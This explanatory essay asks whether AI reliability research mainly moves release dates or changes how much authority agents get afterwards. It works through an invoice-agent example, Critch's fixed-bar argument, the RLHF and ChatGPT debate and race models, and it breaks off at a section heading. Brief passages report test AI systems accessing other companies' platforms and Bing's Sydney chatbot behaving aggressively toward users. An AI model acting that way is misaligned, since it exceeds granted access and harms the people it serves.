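# Does reliability decide whether AI systems are released, or only how much autonomy and trust they receive?

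## Release, delegated authority and reliability defined

Reliability is how consistently a system behaves correctly under stated conditions, including how predictable and severe its failures are. Engineers have studied it in aircraft and power stations for decades. It matters more in AI now that companies sell AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment account. An agent's mistake can delete records or send money to the wrong place, while a chatbot's mistake gives someone a wrong answer. Researchers have therefore begun to look for ways to make agents' mistakes less frequent and less severe.

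A developer decides whether and when to release a system. After release, the developer and its customers decide how much the system may do without a person approving each action. Better reliability might affect either decision, with quite different consequences, so what this research achieves depends on which one it changes.

Suppose a developer has a release bar, a level of quality below which it will not release, and only unreliability keeps the system below it. Research that improves reliability then mostly brings the release date forward. The system is no better at release than it would have been otherwise, because the developer releases it on reaching the bar in either case. Customers get it earlier, along with whatever good and harm it does. Now suppose that competitive pressure, meaning what a developer loses by releasing later than its rivals, fixes the date. The same research then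 makes the system better on that date. That seems purely beneficial, though customers who see fewer mistakes may also stop checking for them and give the system larger jobs. Anyone deciding how much to spend on reliability research needs to know which description is closer to the truth. Both may well apply, with unreliability delaying some products and competition speeding up the release of others.

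### Two margins from labour economics

Economists faced a similar problem in studying working hours, and their terms fit this one. Blundell, Bozio and Laroque (2011), in *Extensive and Intensive Margins of Labour Supply*, separate whether a person works (the extensive margin) from how much that person works (the intensive margin). They write a person's total hours in a year as H = p × h, where p is the fraction of the year in which the person has a job and h measures how intensely the person works while employed.

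In their examples, worker A has a job all year and works at a steady pace. Worker B also works all year, but for three quarters of A's hours each month. Worker C keeps A's pace for nine months and has no job for the other three. B and C work the same total hours, but B's shortfall comes entirely from shorter hours while employed (the intensive margin), and C's comes entirely from months without a job (the extensive margin). A policy that helped C find a summer job might not help B.

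Whole countries can differ in the same way. Blundell and colleagues found that between 1968 and 2008 Britain's employment rate rose roughly in line with America's, while hours per British worker fell along with those in France. Neither change is visible in total hours per person. Confusing the margins also produces wrong estimates of cause and effect. Blundell and colleagues recount that early studies overstated how much married women adjusted their hours because the studies left out the fixed costs of taking a job. Someone who saw better reliability followed by more use of AI could make a similar mistake, crediting reliability with an earlier release when it had only widened the use of systems that were coming out anyway.

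For technologies, the extensive margin is usually measured by the date of adoption. Comin and Mestieri Ferrer (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied 25 technologies across 132 countries. They used the lag before a country adopts a technology as the extensive margin and the technology's eventual penetration as the intensive margin. Indonesia adopted steam and motor ships 131 years after the United Kingdom, while Vietnam adopted personal computers only 11 years after the United States. Yet the gap in penetration was wider for computers than for ships, so a technology can arrive early and still see little use. Over two centuries, adoption lags generally converged across countries while penetration rates diverged.

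For AI, the extensive margin is whether and when a developer releases a system. Release means making the system available to people outside the developer. The intensive margin is how much authority, access and unsupervised work people give the system after release. Access means what the system can reach, such as a bank account or a supplier database. Delegated authority, the part of the intensive margin that matters most for harm, is the set of actions a system may take without a person approving each one.

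The analogy with labour economics is imperfect because, in the simplest labour models, the same worker decides both whether to work and for how long. With AI, the developer alone chooses the release date, while the system's authority depends on the developer's product limits and the permissions each customer sets. The people who consider reliability when deciding on release may therefore differ from those who consider it when granting authority, and they may see different evidence.

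### An agent that handles supplier invoices

A software company might build an agent for accounts departments. The agent would read each supplier invoice as it arrives, compare it with the original order, and work out how much the customer owes and to which account. The company could use it in four ways.

| Arrangement | What the agent does for customers | What the customer's staff do |
|---|---|---|
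| Withheld | Nothing | Handle invoices as before |
| Released to draft payments | Prepares each payment | Approve or reject every payment |
| Released to pay small sums | Pays invoices below a set limit, drafts the rest | Approve payments above the limit |
| Released to pay anything unreviewed | Pays every invoice | Do not check payments beforehand |

Selling a previously withheld agent for drafting payments is a change on the extensive margin. Expanding its authority from drafts to small payments, or from small payments to all payments, is a change on the intensive margin. The agent can be identical in each case, but the consequences of an error differ. An attentive clerk can correct a misread account number on a draft in a minute, whereas the same error by an agent with full authority sends money to the wrong person.

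The company also does not have to start the agent with little authority and increase it over time. It could release the agent with permission to make payments without review, or sell it only for drafts and never give it more authority. An agent too erratic to pay bills may still be worth buying for drafts, so unreliability that rules out high authority does not automatically rule out release.

### What reliability means for an agent

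In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system operates without failure for a specified period in a specified environment. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents used in companies, takes this definition from a 1990 standard of the engineers' association IEEE. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework, adopts a closely related definition from an international standard.

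This is enough to test a pump, but it leaves a lot undefined for an agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classical definition needs a clear notion of failure, a known distribution of demands and fixed operating conditions, and that agents at present have none of these. The invoice agent might pay the right supplier the right amount but skip the step that would catch a fraudulent change of bank details, and it is unclear whether that counts as a failure. Suppliers also redesign their invoices, and the customer replaces its accounting software, so last year's test conditions no longer hold.

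Rabanser and colleagues therefore offer measures that researchers can compute today, rather than a new definition. They group these measures under four concerns they found repeatedly in the standards for aviation, nuclear power, cars, railways and industrial processes.

A system is consistent if it does the same thing when someone runs it again under identical conditions. Their example of inconsistency is an airline's customer service agent that grants the same refund request on three attempts out of five and refuses it on the other two. Their measure of consistent outcomes is zero for an agent that succeeds half the time on every task, and one for an agent that, on each task, either always succeeds or always fails. An agent that can never do a certain job is perfectly consistent at it, because the measure is meant to leave skill out.

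Robustness is how well a system keeps working when conditions change, such as when a request is reworded, data arrives in a new format, or a tool times out. An AI travel agent that lacks robustness might book the right flight for someone who asks to leave "Friday morning" but the wrong one for someone who types "Friday AM".

Predictability concerns whether people can tell beforehand which work will go wrong. Suppose a code-reviewing agent reports 90% confidence in findings that are right 55% of the time. A team that lets it block changes automatically whenever its confidence exceeds 85% will stall a lot of sound code. An agent that reports 70% confidence in every finding, and is right 70% of the time, has accurate confidence scores, but they don't help users choose which findings to check.

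The fourth concern is bounded severity, which Rabanser and colleagues call "safety" in a deliberately narrow sense. Two file-management agents could each complete 80% of their tasks and get the same accuracy score, even if one occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder and the other has twice permanently deleted shared documents. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and an average over ordinary mistakes would not show whether an aircraft met that target. For the same reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave severity out of their overall reliability score and report it separately.

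How desirable these properties are depends on the task. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be consistent but nearly useless. Customers using AI for accounts payable, however, would probably not want its output to vary.

### Reliability and capability

Capability is what a system can do at its best or on average, even if it doesn't do so every time. Two agents can each complete 60% of their tasks on average but fail in different ways. One always succeeds at the same tasks and always fails at the rest, while the other has a 60% chance of succeeding at any given task. A manager can learn which tasks the first agent handles and assign it only those, but can't do this with the second because it may fail at any task.

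One objection is that the difference between capability and reliability will disappear as models improve, since an agent that is always right is also always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy, but answer that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder ones. In their own tests of 15 models, two years of large capability gains brought only small gains in reliability, which supports the distinction for now. The objection is stronger for a single narrow job such as reading invoices, which will not get harder each year and where accuracy could come close to perfect. The severity of failures would still matter, because a company that processes invoices in bulk will encounter even the rare ones.

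How much reliability matters depends on how much authority the agent has. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that completes 90% of its work and fails at the other 10% without any pattern could serve well as an assistant but still be unacceptable working on its own. If the invoice agent had that record and only drafted payments, it would spare the clerk most of the typing, and the clerk could catch the errors by the tedious but workable method of reading every draft. If it could pay invoices without review, one payment in ten would be wrong and nobody would know which.

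If the success rate stays at 90% but the failures are predictable, for example because they all come from handwritten invoices, the customer can send those invoices to a person and let the agent pay the others. The customer can then give the agent a lot of authority even though it is no more capable than before. Whether the customer does so depends on trust, the willingness to rely on a system without checking its work. A user's trust may be higher or lower than the agent's reliability warrants.

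Most of this literature uses the word "deployment", which blurs the distinction between release and delegated authority. Rabanser and colleagues call reliability a hard prerequisite for deployment in fully automated work, which is a claim about authority. They also note that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because people review the output. Pan and colleagues found that practitioners named reliability as their main development problem even though their agents were in use, and explained this by the tight limits that teams put on what the agents could do. NIST recommends basing the decision "to commission or deploy" a system on its trustworthiness, costs and benefits, which does not separate the customer's choice from the developer's.

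### Hard cases

Developers often release a system to selected customers first. OpenAI began rolling out its flagship model GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations on 3 September 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* said paying ChatGPT users and outside programmers would get access over the following days. Because those first organizations are outside the developer, this counts as release, and the extensive margin moved on 3 September. When only a few days separate first and wider access, the choice of release date matters little. If the gap lasted a year, a single date would mislead, and it would be better to record the share of intended customers who have access. Blundell and colleagues similarly measure the fraction of a year a person spends in work instead of recording a plain yes or no, because whether someone worked can depend on whether the period is a week or a year.

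Whether a decision concerns release also depends on what counts as one system. According to Mint's *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra*, OpenAI offers Astra for Law, a configuration of GPT-6.2 Astra with a legal search index and special instructions, only to eligible business customers. This is a selective release if Astra for Law is a separate product, but if it is the general model with an extra tool, the restriction concerns what the model can access and belongs to the intensive margin. The same problem arises with versions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which could count as either an unreleased system or a delayed upgrade.

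Releasing a system with a feature removed, like the invoice agent that can draft but not pay, belongs to the intensive margin. This classification is less clear when the missing feature is the reason customers would buy the product. If hardly any of them would still want what remains, it is reasonable to treat the system as withheld. It also helps to record who imposed the limit, because a customer can raise its own payment ceiling at any time but must wait for the developer to add a missing function. To the customer, that wait feels much like waiting for a release, even though the agent is already on sale.

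A system used only by its developer's own staff counts as withheld on the extensive margin, however heavily they rely on it. Withheld systems can still cause harm outside the company. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed a series of incidents in which test versions of their technology accessed other companies' platforms online. An unreleased system with wide authority can do more damage than a released one that only writes drafts, so any count of total harm has to include internal use separately.

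Whether a deployment counts as internal also depends on whose system is meant. Pan and colleagues found that 52% of the deployed agents in their survey primarily served internal employees, and the teams they interviewed said they started with their own staff because mistakes do less harm there and supervision is closer. But most of the agents in their case studies ran on models bought from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a deployment is internal use for the firm that built the agent, but the company that sold the model has already released it, so the firm's caution operates on the intensive margin.

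To a customer, the choice to adopt or decline a released product looks like an extensive decision. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026), an economic model of workers who must spend time supervising an AI tool in order to use it, treats it that way, defining the extensive margin as the set of uses that people adopt and the intensive margin as partial versus all-in use. Comin and Mestieri Ferrer instead date the extensive margin from when a technology enters production in a country, and count people there who do without it as lowering its penetration. Their convention better suits a question about release dates. Under it, an invoice agent that is on sale but switched off at a given firm has passed the extensive margin and has zero authority at that firm.

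People may delegate nothing to an AI system for reasons that have little to do with errors. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), a study of agent configurations on the code-sharing site GitHub, found that availability alone could not explain lower adoption in the best-educated and highest-paid occupations. It suggests that these professionals may be unable to specify their work in advance or may prefer not to, but the data do not show which. Greater reliability could lead a finance director who fears a misdirected payment to use an invoice agent, but it would make much less difference to an accountant who cannot, or will not, write down how she judges a doubtful bill.

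## The argument that reliability decides when a system is released

A company that will not sell an AI system until it is reliable enough will sell it sooner if someone finds a way to make it more reliable. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, used this reasoning to argue that research on out-of-distribution robustness, meaning correct behaviour in conditions unlike those of a system's training, does little to protect humanity. He rated ten fields by how much they contribute to existential safety, which he defined as preventing AI from posing risks as grave as human extinction. Out-of-distribution robustness got 1 out of 10, while interpretability, the study of how models work internally, got 8. He called all the scores entirely subjective.

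Critch gave two reasons for the low score. He thought that researchers in the field seldom reflect on how society works, so they don't see the effects of what they help to build. Only his second reason concerns release. He expected companies to use progress in robustness mostly to put more AI products into service sooner. He made a similar complaint about alignment research, the effort to get AI systems to do what people want, and added that faster rollout leaves society less time to agree on treaties governing AI.

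Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, asked in a comment under Critch's post whether he was assuming that developers release a technology once its reliability reaches some level X. If so, research could not change the reliability of released systems, because it would always be X. Critch replied that this was "more or less" his assumption. His argument then runs as follows:

1. Reliability outweighs every other consideration when a developer decides whether to release.
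2. The release bar stays at the same level however fast reliability improves.
3. Research that improves reliability therefore changes the date on which a system reaches the bar, and leaves its reliability on that date as it would have been.

Critch wrote that progress in robustness "mostly just moves deployment-day a bit earlier in time". He did not want people to fear the research or stop discussing it, but he claimed that the research contributes little of direct value to humanity's long-term future.

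He also had a separate reason to expect little from an extra robustness researcher. Companies need robustness to ship products, so they will fund the work, and he expected the field to be hardly neglected by 2030. That could justify a low score even if the release bar were not fixed. For the same reason, one more researcher will not bring many release dates forward by much.

### A fixed bar in numbers

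Suppose the invoice agent mishandles 8% of invoices, its failure rate halves every 12 months, and its developer will release it when the rate reaches 1%. Getting from 8% to 1% takes three halvings, so the developer releases it at month 36. If research makes the rate halve every 9 months instead, the developer releases it at month 27, with the same 1% failure rate.

In general, the release date is T = h × log₂(f / b), where h is the time the failure rate takes to halve, f is the starting failure rate and b is the bar. Research reduces h, which makes T earlier, but the failure rate at release is still b.

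The research brings release forward by more when the bar is stricter. If the developer required 0.1%, release would come at about month 76 on the slower path and month 57 on the faster one. That is 19 months earlier, compared with 9 months earlier at the 1% bar.

The argument is incomplete because reliability keeps improving after release. By month 36, the faster path has halved its error rate a fourth time, to 0.5%, while the slower path has just reached 1%. A customer who would have bought the agent at month 36 in either case gets half as many errors because of the research, provided the developer keeps updating the product. Reliability on release day is the same on both paths only because the faster path's release comes nine months earlier.

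This omission matters less for the systems that most concerned Critch, who was writing about the release of transformative technology. If such a system could do irreversible damage in its first months, later improvements might come too late. A customer using an invoice agent, however, can recover most misdirected payments and will benefit from the better version. Whether the improvement outweighs nine extra months of exposure to errors depends on the total harm, and therefore on how people use the agent in that time.

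### Releasing on combined quality

Christiano thought it more plausible that developers weigh several kinds of quality together. His example was a developer that releases a system when the sum of its reliability and speed reaches a threshold. In that case, he argued, better reliability research makes the released system more reliable but slower.

For example, a system might be released once its reliability and speed, in arbitrary units, add up to 24. If both start at zero and grow by 1 a month, release comes at month 12, with 12 units of each. If research makes reliability grow by 2 a month instead, the total grows by 3 a month and reaches 24 at month 8, with reliability at 16 and speed at 8. Customers get the system four months sooner, and it is more reliable but slower to answer than it would otherwise have been.

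In both models, the research brings release forward, but the models differ in how much quality customers gain. Both can be written as a single rule under which the developer releases when a weighted average of reliability and speed reaches 12, with weight w on reliability and 1 − w on speed. Equal weights reproduce Christiano's example, and a weight of 100% on reliability gives Critch's fixed bar. Every version of the rule leads to release at month 12 with reliability 12 if the research is not done, but the results differ widely if it is.

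| Weight on reliability | Release month with research | Reliability at release |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (fixed bar) | 6 | 12 |
| 90% | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| 50% (Christiano's example) | 8 | 16 |
| 10% | 10.9 | 21.8 |
| 0% | 12 | 24 |

When Christiano pressed him, Critch answered that reliability dominates decisions about real-world technology so much that treating it as the only factor seemed roughly correct. If he is right about that dominance, the 90% row suggests that this is a fair approximation, because a small weight on speed hardly changes his result. But if reliability has only half the weight, a third of the possible gain in quality is still present at release, and if it has a tenth, most of the gain is.

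If reliability and speed are added together, enough speed can make up for any amount of unreliability. A system with no reliability would qualify for release once its speed reached 24, even though no accounts department would buy it. Real developers probably set a minimum reliability as well as trading it off against speed. Suppose the developer requires reliability of at least 14 in addition to a total of 24. Without the research, it releases the system in month 14 with reliability 14. With the research, the system reaches the minimum in month 7, but its total is then only 21, so the developer releases it in month 8 with reliability 16. The research combines the effects in the two models, bringing release forward by six months and raising reliability at release by two units.

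### Whether the bar stays where it is

A developer might respond to faster progress by requiring a lower error rate before release. On the faster path in the invoice example, a developer that lowered its limit from 1% to 0.5% would release at month 36, the same time as it would have without the research, but customers would get half the errors. If it lowered the limit to about 0.7%, it would release midway through month 32, and the research would have led to both an earlier release and a more reliable product.

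Developers have some reason to require higher reliability when a system does more important work. Critch calculated how sure we would need to be of each operation if AI systems were to carry out a million consequential ones, such as making a decision or upgrading another system, without causing a disaster. To be just 55% sure that all of them are safe, we would need to be about 99.99994% sure of each. A 1% failure rate that is acceptable for invoices would be far too high for these operations.

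Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, measure reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 90% reliability is one nine and 99.99% is four. They write that in many settings the remaining risk is acceptable beyond some level of reliability, but that no such level exists for existential risks because a single failure would be permanent. Each added nine cuts the chance of catastrophe tenfold, so further research stays valuable however reliable the system already is.

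That argument is about where the bar for release should be, but a company chooses its bar partly by what will sell. In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger describes a "ditch of danger". He says nobody has much incentive to deploy a badly aligned system, but the incentive becomes huge as alignment improves and the system starts doing useful things, even though it still makes mistakes and nobody knows quite how it works. On this account, a commercial bar exists, as Critch assumed, but it is well below the level at which the system deserves trust, so research can make a system good enough to release while it is still dangerous.

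Governments can set a higher standard for release than companies would. Koen Holtman, who once worked for a maker of medical equipment, pointed out in a comment on Critch's post that medical device regulators audit the records of a product's development and can keep it off the market if the process falls short. He thought the same measures could apply to other powerful AI systems without any new technology. If so, the standard depends on law and politics at least as much as on the state of research.

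Robustness research might still influence the law by making stricter rules practical. Critch believes that technical work helps most when it shows that companies can meet a public demand, since legislators are reluctant to require the impossible. Two commenters used this idea to argue against him. One, Nisan, defended alignment research against the charge that it speeds up deployment, arguing that companies would otherwise release AI with "slipshod alignment" and that better techniques could make it legitimate to demand more of them. The other, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, defended robustness research with the example of a rule that language systems must almost never trick people into thinking they are human. Developers would need some way to train systems to follow the rule, and robustness research to make them follow it in every situation.

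Another difficulty is particular to out-of-distribution robustness. A developer can apply its bar only to failures it sees before release, and this research is about failures that appear when conditions change. The invoice agent might fail on 1% of test invoices and 3% of its customers' invoices. If research reduced the customers' figure to 2% without changing the test figure, the released agent would be better, but the release date would not move. Christiano made a related point in his comment, where he described the field's basic goal as checking that a system will keep a property that researchers can test for only during training. Better tests could even delay a release by exposing failures that would otherwise have appeared in use. Critch's argument therefore applies best to robustness that developers can already measure.

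### Whether reliability dominates the decision

The reliability needed for release also depends on what the developer is offering. If the developer can already sell the invoice agent as a drafting tool with an 8% failure rate, research that reduced the rate to 1% would not affect the first release, only when the developer switched on automatic payments. The companies that Pan and colleagues studied were in roughly this position, since they already used agents within tight limits.

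Reliability is more likely to decide whether a product is released when the product is worthless unless it is trusted to act on its own. A surgical robot has no market if a surgeon must redo every cut. An unreliable chatbot can still be useful, because people can read its text before they act on it. Critch wrote about "real-world technology" in general, but his premise may be true of robots and medical devices and false of chatbots.

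### Human feedback and ChatGPT

The best-known historical test of the argument is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a second model to predict how people will judge the original model's answers, then adjust the original to produce answers that the second model scores highly. RLHF is a form of preference learning, the other field to which Critch gave 1 out of 10. He predicted in 2020 that progress in preference learning would help companies release usable products more quickly. Two years later OpenAI used RLHF to build ChatGPT, which by one estimate had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch.

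Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, as groundwork for methods in which AI helps people supervise tasks they cannot judge unaided. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended that work against the charge that it had mainly made AI more profitable. He argued that human feedback was not yet very important commercially, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that others would have adopted it anyway as it became more important. He later added a wild guess that his own work at OpenAI on human feedback and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

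Christiano also doubted that delay would have been worth much. He argued that if researchers had avoided human feedback, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up more abruptly. He compared avoiding it to lobbying against improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes will turn the public against taxation.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed sharply in the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He thought human feedback was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the earlier model GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano instead credited ChatGPT's success to OpenAI having trained it to talk directly to ordinary users and made it easy to try, and to the public not having noticed how good language models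 had become.

Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which made his $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano found that range plausible and guessed that, all things considered, not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the new money would go more directly towards building such systems. He credited human feedback with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which implies an estimate of at least four to eight weeks for the technique itself.

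These figures measure how much ChatGPT's release accelerated AI in general. They do not settle Critch's argument, which depends on how much later ChatGPT would have appeared without human feedback, and neither man estimated that. Christiano did say that the team behind ChatGPT, led by John Schulman, would have developed human feedback or something equally good without him. Habryka replied that Schulman was himself motivated by safety, and that nobody had pointed to a capabilities-focused laboratory that had built such a system independently.

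Christiano's main evidence that human feedback made little difference was a comparison between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI used reinforcement learning only for text-davinci-003, and he had seen comparisons that found real but modest improvements. Other participants in the discussion under *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* noted that this comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of human feedback. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on the answers that human reviewers rated highest, so both models had learned from human judgments. The two may also have differed in their training data. The comparison is therefore poor evidence about what OpenAI could have released without any human feedback.

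Habryka saw a better test in February 2023, when Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine. The chatbot, known as Sydney, was aggressive towards its users. Habryka relied on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it with the next best method after human feedback. If the guess was right, he argued in the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, the choice between the two methods determined whether the product was viable. Another participant added that average scores on ordinary benchmarks are a poor guide to how a chatbot copes with people who set out to abuse it.

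Sydney supports Habryka's view that human feedback greatly improved chatbots, but Microsoft's decision to release it is hard to reconcile with a fixed bar for reliability. If Microsoft did go without human feedback, it released a worse product, perhaps because it did not want to fall behind its rivals. Under a fixed bar, going without feedback would have delayed the release rather than lowered the product's quality.

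Other evidence from the period suggests that reliability was not decisive. OpenAI was already selling outside programmers access to text-davinci-002 before it launched ChatGPT, so models of that kind had been released without reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano also noted that Anthropic had trained a very similar conversational agent well before ChatGPT and had chosen to keep it for research. The two companies had comparable technology but made opposite decisions about release, so something other than reliability must have mattered to at least one of them. Human feedback may well have led to an earlier chatbot for the general public, where embarrassing answers are damaging, but it did not determine when language models of that quality first became available outside their developers.

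A commenter on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* objected to Christiano's defence of his work on human feedback. The commenter argued that if others would have developed the technique anyway, his work had achieved nothing, and if they would not have, it had done harm by advancing AI. Christiano replied that doing something sooner or differently still matters, and that most science and engineering has its effect by making things happen sooner. He accepted that the work had downsides as well as benefits and wanted people to compare their sizes. His view is close to Critch's view that research changes when things happen, though Christiano thinks starting earlier on safety techniques is worthwhile.

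### The dispute over capabilities externalities

Hendrycks and Mazeika say that safety research has "capabilities externalities" when it also improves AI systems' general abilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning and planning. They think greater capability can both help and harm safety, since a more intelligent system can avoid more accidents but also do more damage. They therefore want safety researchers to show that their work improved safety more than general progress would have anyway, preferably without advancing capabilities at all.

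In their procedure, researchers measure how much a method improves safety, such as resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, and then check whether it also improves a stand-in for general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Hendrycks and Mazeika found that some methods of detecting unusual inputs pass this test, because they improve detection without much change in accuracy. Human-feedback training does worse because users prefer cleverer answers, so training a model to satisfy them on a broad range of tasks can amount to making it more intelligent.

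Christiano objected to this standard in an online exchange with Dan Hendrycks after ChatGPT's launch. He argued that unreliability is a major obstacle to many uses of machine learning, so any research that makes practical systems more robust also makes AI products more valuable. The same goes for work that stops models from confidently stating falsehoods, a problem that was then holding back companies like Google. If commercial value counts as an externality, almost all useful safety research has one.

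Hendrycks replied that commercial value is different from general capability. He agreed that companies are more likely to deploy systems they consider safe, which could bring the dangers of AI closer, but he thought this effect was very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. Making image-recognition systems resistant to misleading inputs had reduced their accuracy on ordinary ones. He was much more worried about human feedback, which he believed had made ChatGPT arrive far earlier than it otherwise would have.

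Hendrycks has the better argument about measurement. Robustness research can leave a model's general abilities unchanged, and a term that covers anything profitable is too broad to be much use. But his test would miss the effect Critch described. A method that helped the invoice agent handle unusual invoices might add nothing to its general accuracy and still bring its release forward by nine months. Hendrycks and Mazeika do consider the objection that safety work leads companies to deploy models earlier, but only where that work creates a false impression of safety, whereas in Critch's argument the system really is more reliable.

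In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) later generalised his position, writing that no technical field, including alignment research, is sure to help humanity regardless of how people apply it. Anyone who accepts that needs to estimate the good and harm in each case, which Christiano also asked for. Christiano proposed valuing research as its safety progress minus X times the acceleration it causes, where X is the rate at which one is willing to trade safety progress against acceleration. He would take ten units of safety with one unit of capability over one unit of safety with none.

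Christiano roughly estimated that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored capabilities externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. On a three-year path to release, that is less than 11 days. The invoice example gives a much larger figure, nine months, because it assumes that unreliability is the only thing delaying the agent's release and that research speeds up improvement by a third. Both assumptions could be true of a particular product even if they aren't true of AI as a whole, so Christiano's figure doesn't rule out large effects on individual release dates.

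## The argument that competition decides when a system is released

Critch assumed that a developer can wait until its system is reliable enough. The opposing argument is that rivals leave it no time to wait. It has four steps:

1. Releasing late is costly, because customers and investors turn to companies whose products are already on sale.
2. Rivals will release their own systems whatever any one developer does.
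3. A developer therefore has to release at about the same time as its rivals, with whatever reliability it has reached by then.
4. Research that improves reliability makes the system better on that date but does not bring the date forward.

Economists have studied the first step for decades. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) cites models of patent races and market entry from 1979 and 1985 in which firms move early to gain an advantage. It also cites 2005 work by Aghion and colleagues, which found that competition encourages innovation up to a point and discourages it beyond that, so more rivals do not always lead to earlier releases.

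### A fixed date in numbers

In the invoice example, the agent's failure rate starts at 8% and halves every 12 months, or every 9 months with the research. Suppose a rival will launch a similar agent in month 24 and the developer has to launch then too. By then the failure rate is 2% without the research and about 1.3% with it. With the research, a customer with 10,000 invoices a year would get about 125 errors instead of 200.

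Under the fixed date, the research removes more than a third of the errors without changing the release month, so nobody is exposed to the agent any earlier. The case for the research therefore looks much stronger than under the fixed bar, where it brought release forward by nine months and left the failure rate at release unchanged.

But the rival must have a reason to launch in month 24. If it is waiting for its own failure rate to reach 2%, and it can also use the published research, it will launch in month 18 and the other developers will have to follow. The research then moves their releases six months earlier, even though they don't control the date. The argument therefore explains when followers release better than it explains when the first developer does. It applies to the first developer only if something other than reliability decides when that developer launches.

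### When delay is costly but possible

Competition may make delay expensive but still possible. Suppose each month of delay costs the developer c, and each percentage point of failure at release costs it k in refunds and lost customers. The developer will wait as long as another month's improvement saves more than c. It will then release the system when the failure rate falls to c × h / (k × ln 2), where h is again the halving time.

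Suppose that, without the research, these costs lead the developer to release in month 24, when the failure rate is 2% and falling by about 0.12 percentage points a month. Any slower improvement would not be worth the delay. With the research, improvement slows to that rate a little before month 22, when the failure rate is 1.5%, so customers get a more reliable agent about two months sooner. The result changes if delay costs half as much or twice as much.

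| Cost of a month's delay | Release without the research | Release with the research |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much | Month 36, 1% failures | Month 31, 0.75% failures |
| As in the example | Month 24, 2% failures | Month 22, 1.5% failures |
| Twice as much | Month 12, 4% failures | Month 13, 3% failures |

When delay costs twice as much, the research leads the developer to release slightly later, because each extra month of work now removes more errors. When delay costs half as much, the research leads it to release about five months earlier. Weak competitive pressure thus gives a result closer to Critch's, although the failure rate at release still falls by a quarter, as it does in every row.

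### A formal race model

These examples treat the rival's behaviour as fixed, but in a race each developer responds to the others. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so a developer with twice the performance of its only rival has a two-thirds chance of winning. The winner gets a prize worth 1 and the others get nothing. If any developer causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize and everyone suffers the damage. In the basic version of the model, the developers' risks of causing a disaster are independent, so if two developers each have a 90% chance of avoiding one, the chance that both avoid it is 81%.

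Performance can also make safety harder to achieve. Jensen and colleagues call this a safety tax, Christiano's term for the extra cost of deploying an aligned system instead of an equivalent unaligned one. They measure it with a number, θ. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety achieved with a given amount of computing power, which would reduce a 90% chance of avoiding disaster to about 82%. If θ is zero, performance has no effect on safety, and if θ is negative, better performance makes the system safer.

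The model's winning rule shows why a close race is dangerous. A developer level with its rival can raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 50.25% by increasing its performance by 1%. A developer with a 90% chance gains only about 0.09 percentage points from the same increase, so it has less reason to take computing power away from safety. Jensen and colleagues found that when the safety tax is high, helping a weaker developer catch up therefore tends to make both put less into safety. But if one developer's computing power becomes cheap enough, its rivals can hardly compete, and it can both win and make disaster very unlikely.

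When the safety tax is low, however, evenly matched developers both keep investing in safety. Widening the gap between them can make the race less safe, because the weaker developer falls behind and cuts back on safety to stay in it. The common claim that close races are unsafe therefore depends on safety and performance being in conflict.

The same equations apply to research that lets developers achieve the same safety with less computing power. Suppose two identical developers face no safety tax, a disaster would do each of them damage equal to half the value of the prize, and their outputs grow with the square root of computing power. If each has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, research that doubles the odds of safety from any given amount of computing power would reduce that chance to about 5.3%, provided neither developer changed its use of computing power. But both would do better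 to move some computing power from safety to performance. Safety's share of the total then falls from 29% to 20%, and each developer's chance of causing a disaster settles at about 6.3%. Most of the benefit remains, but the fixed-date example is somewhat too optimistic because it assumes that developers use all of the research to reduce errors.

Jensen and colleagues could not solve their model with algebra, so they tested their claims by computer at many combinations of values. They describe the results as robust observations, not mathematical proofs. The model shows how a race can reduce spending on safety. But each developer makes its choice only once and the model has no release date, so it can't show whether a race decides when a system is released.

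### An experiment with people in a race

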